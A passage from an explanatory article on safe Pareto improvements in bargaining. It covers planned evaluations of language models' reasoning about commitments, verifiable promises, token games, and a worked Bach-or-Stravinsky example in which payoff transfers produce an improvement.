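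The agenda therefore includes plans to test whether current language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, or overlook a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable. The tests would also check whether models can identify such improvements, reason about other parties' incentives and recognise which questions experts still dispute. Testing would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to run such tests and what should count as a clear failure.

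This work is at an early stage. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first evaluations and is building a benchmark of how well models understand the theory, but has very limited capacity for the project. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given substantial background material, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. They expect that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and are unsure how much can be learned about future models from today's.

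### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements don't require readable code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. The simplest is *disarmament*, a promise not to use certain actions. But deciding whether disarmament can produce a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method solves this problem efficiently in every case.

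Players can also use a *token game*, in which they announce moves that have no effect in themselves. They promise in advance what they will actually do after each combination of announcements. The token game must have the same structure as the original, so each player's payoffs may differ only in scale and starting point. The players can then expect to choose as they would have in the original game, but with better results.

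This requirement directly addresses the problem of rising demands, but it rules out any improvement in the running game if the players can only choose which concerts to attend. Both (4, 1) and (2, 2) are efficient, so a change that harms neither player must leave these payoffs unchanged. If rescaling and shifting a player's payoffs leaves two different values unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, so a missed concert still gives (0, 0).

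Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) prove in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that token games of this kind remain impossible in such cases even if players can promise to destroy some of their own payoffs. So a floor of (2, 1) has to change the players' incentives, as it did in the calculations above.

The same paper also considers promises to pay either the other player or outsiders who bet on the result of the token game. In randomly generated games, these promises made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common, and payments between the players were especially effective.

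Letting the players transfer points to each other makes one possible in the running game too, as another original calculation shows. If both announce Stravinsky, they go to Bach and player 1 gives player 2 one point. If their announcements differ, a lottery sends them both to Bach with probability 2/5, and player 2 gives player 1 whatever points it gets there.

| | Player 2 announces B | Player 2 announces S |
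|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 announces B** | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 announces S** | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

Player 1's new payoffs are half its old ones plus 2, and player 2's are unchanged. The players' incentives are therefore the same as before, and each is still firm a third of the time in the equilibrium where both randomize. Player 1's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.33, while player 2's stays at 1.33. Since player 2 gains nothing, it has no reason of its own to agree. Player 1 also can't compensate player 2 for agreeing and keep the improvement safe, because player 1 would then get less than 4 whenever both announced Bach.
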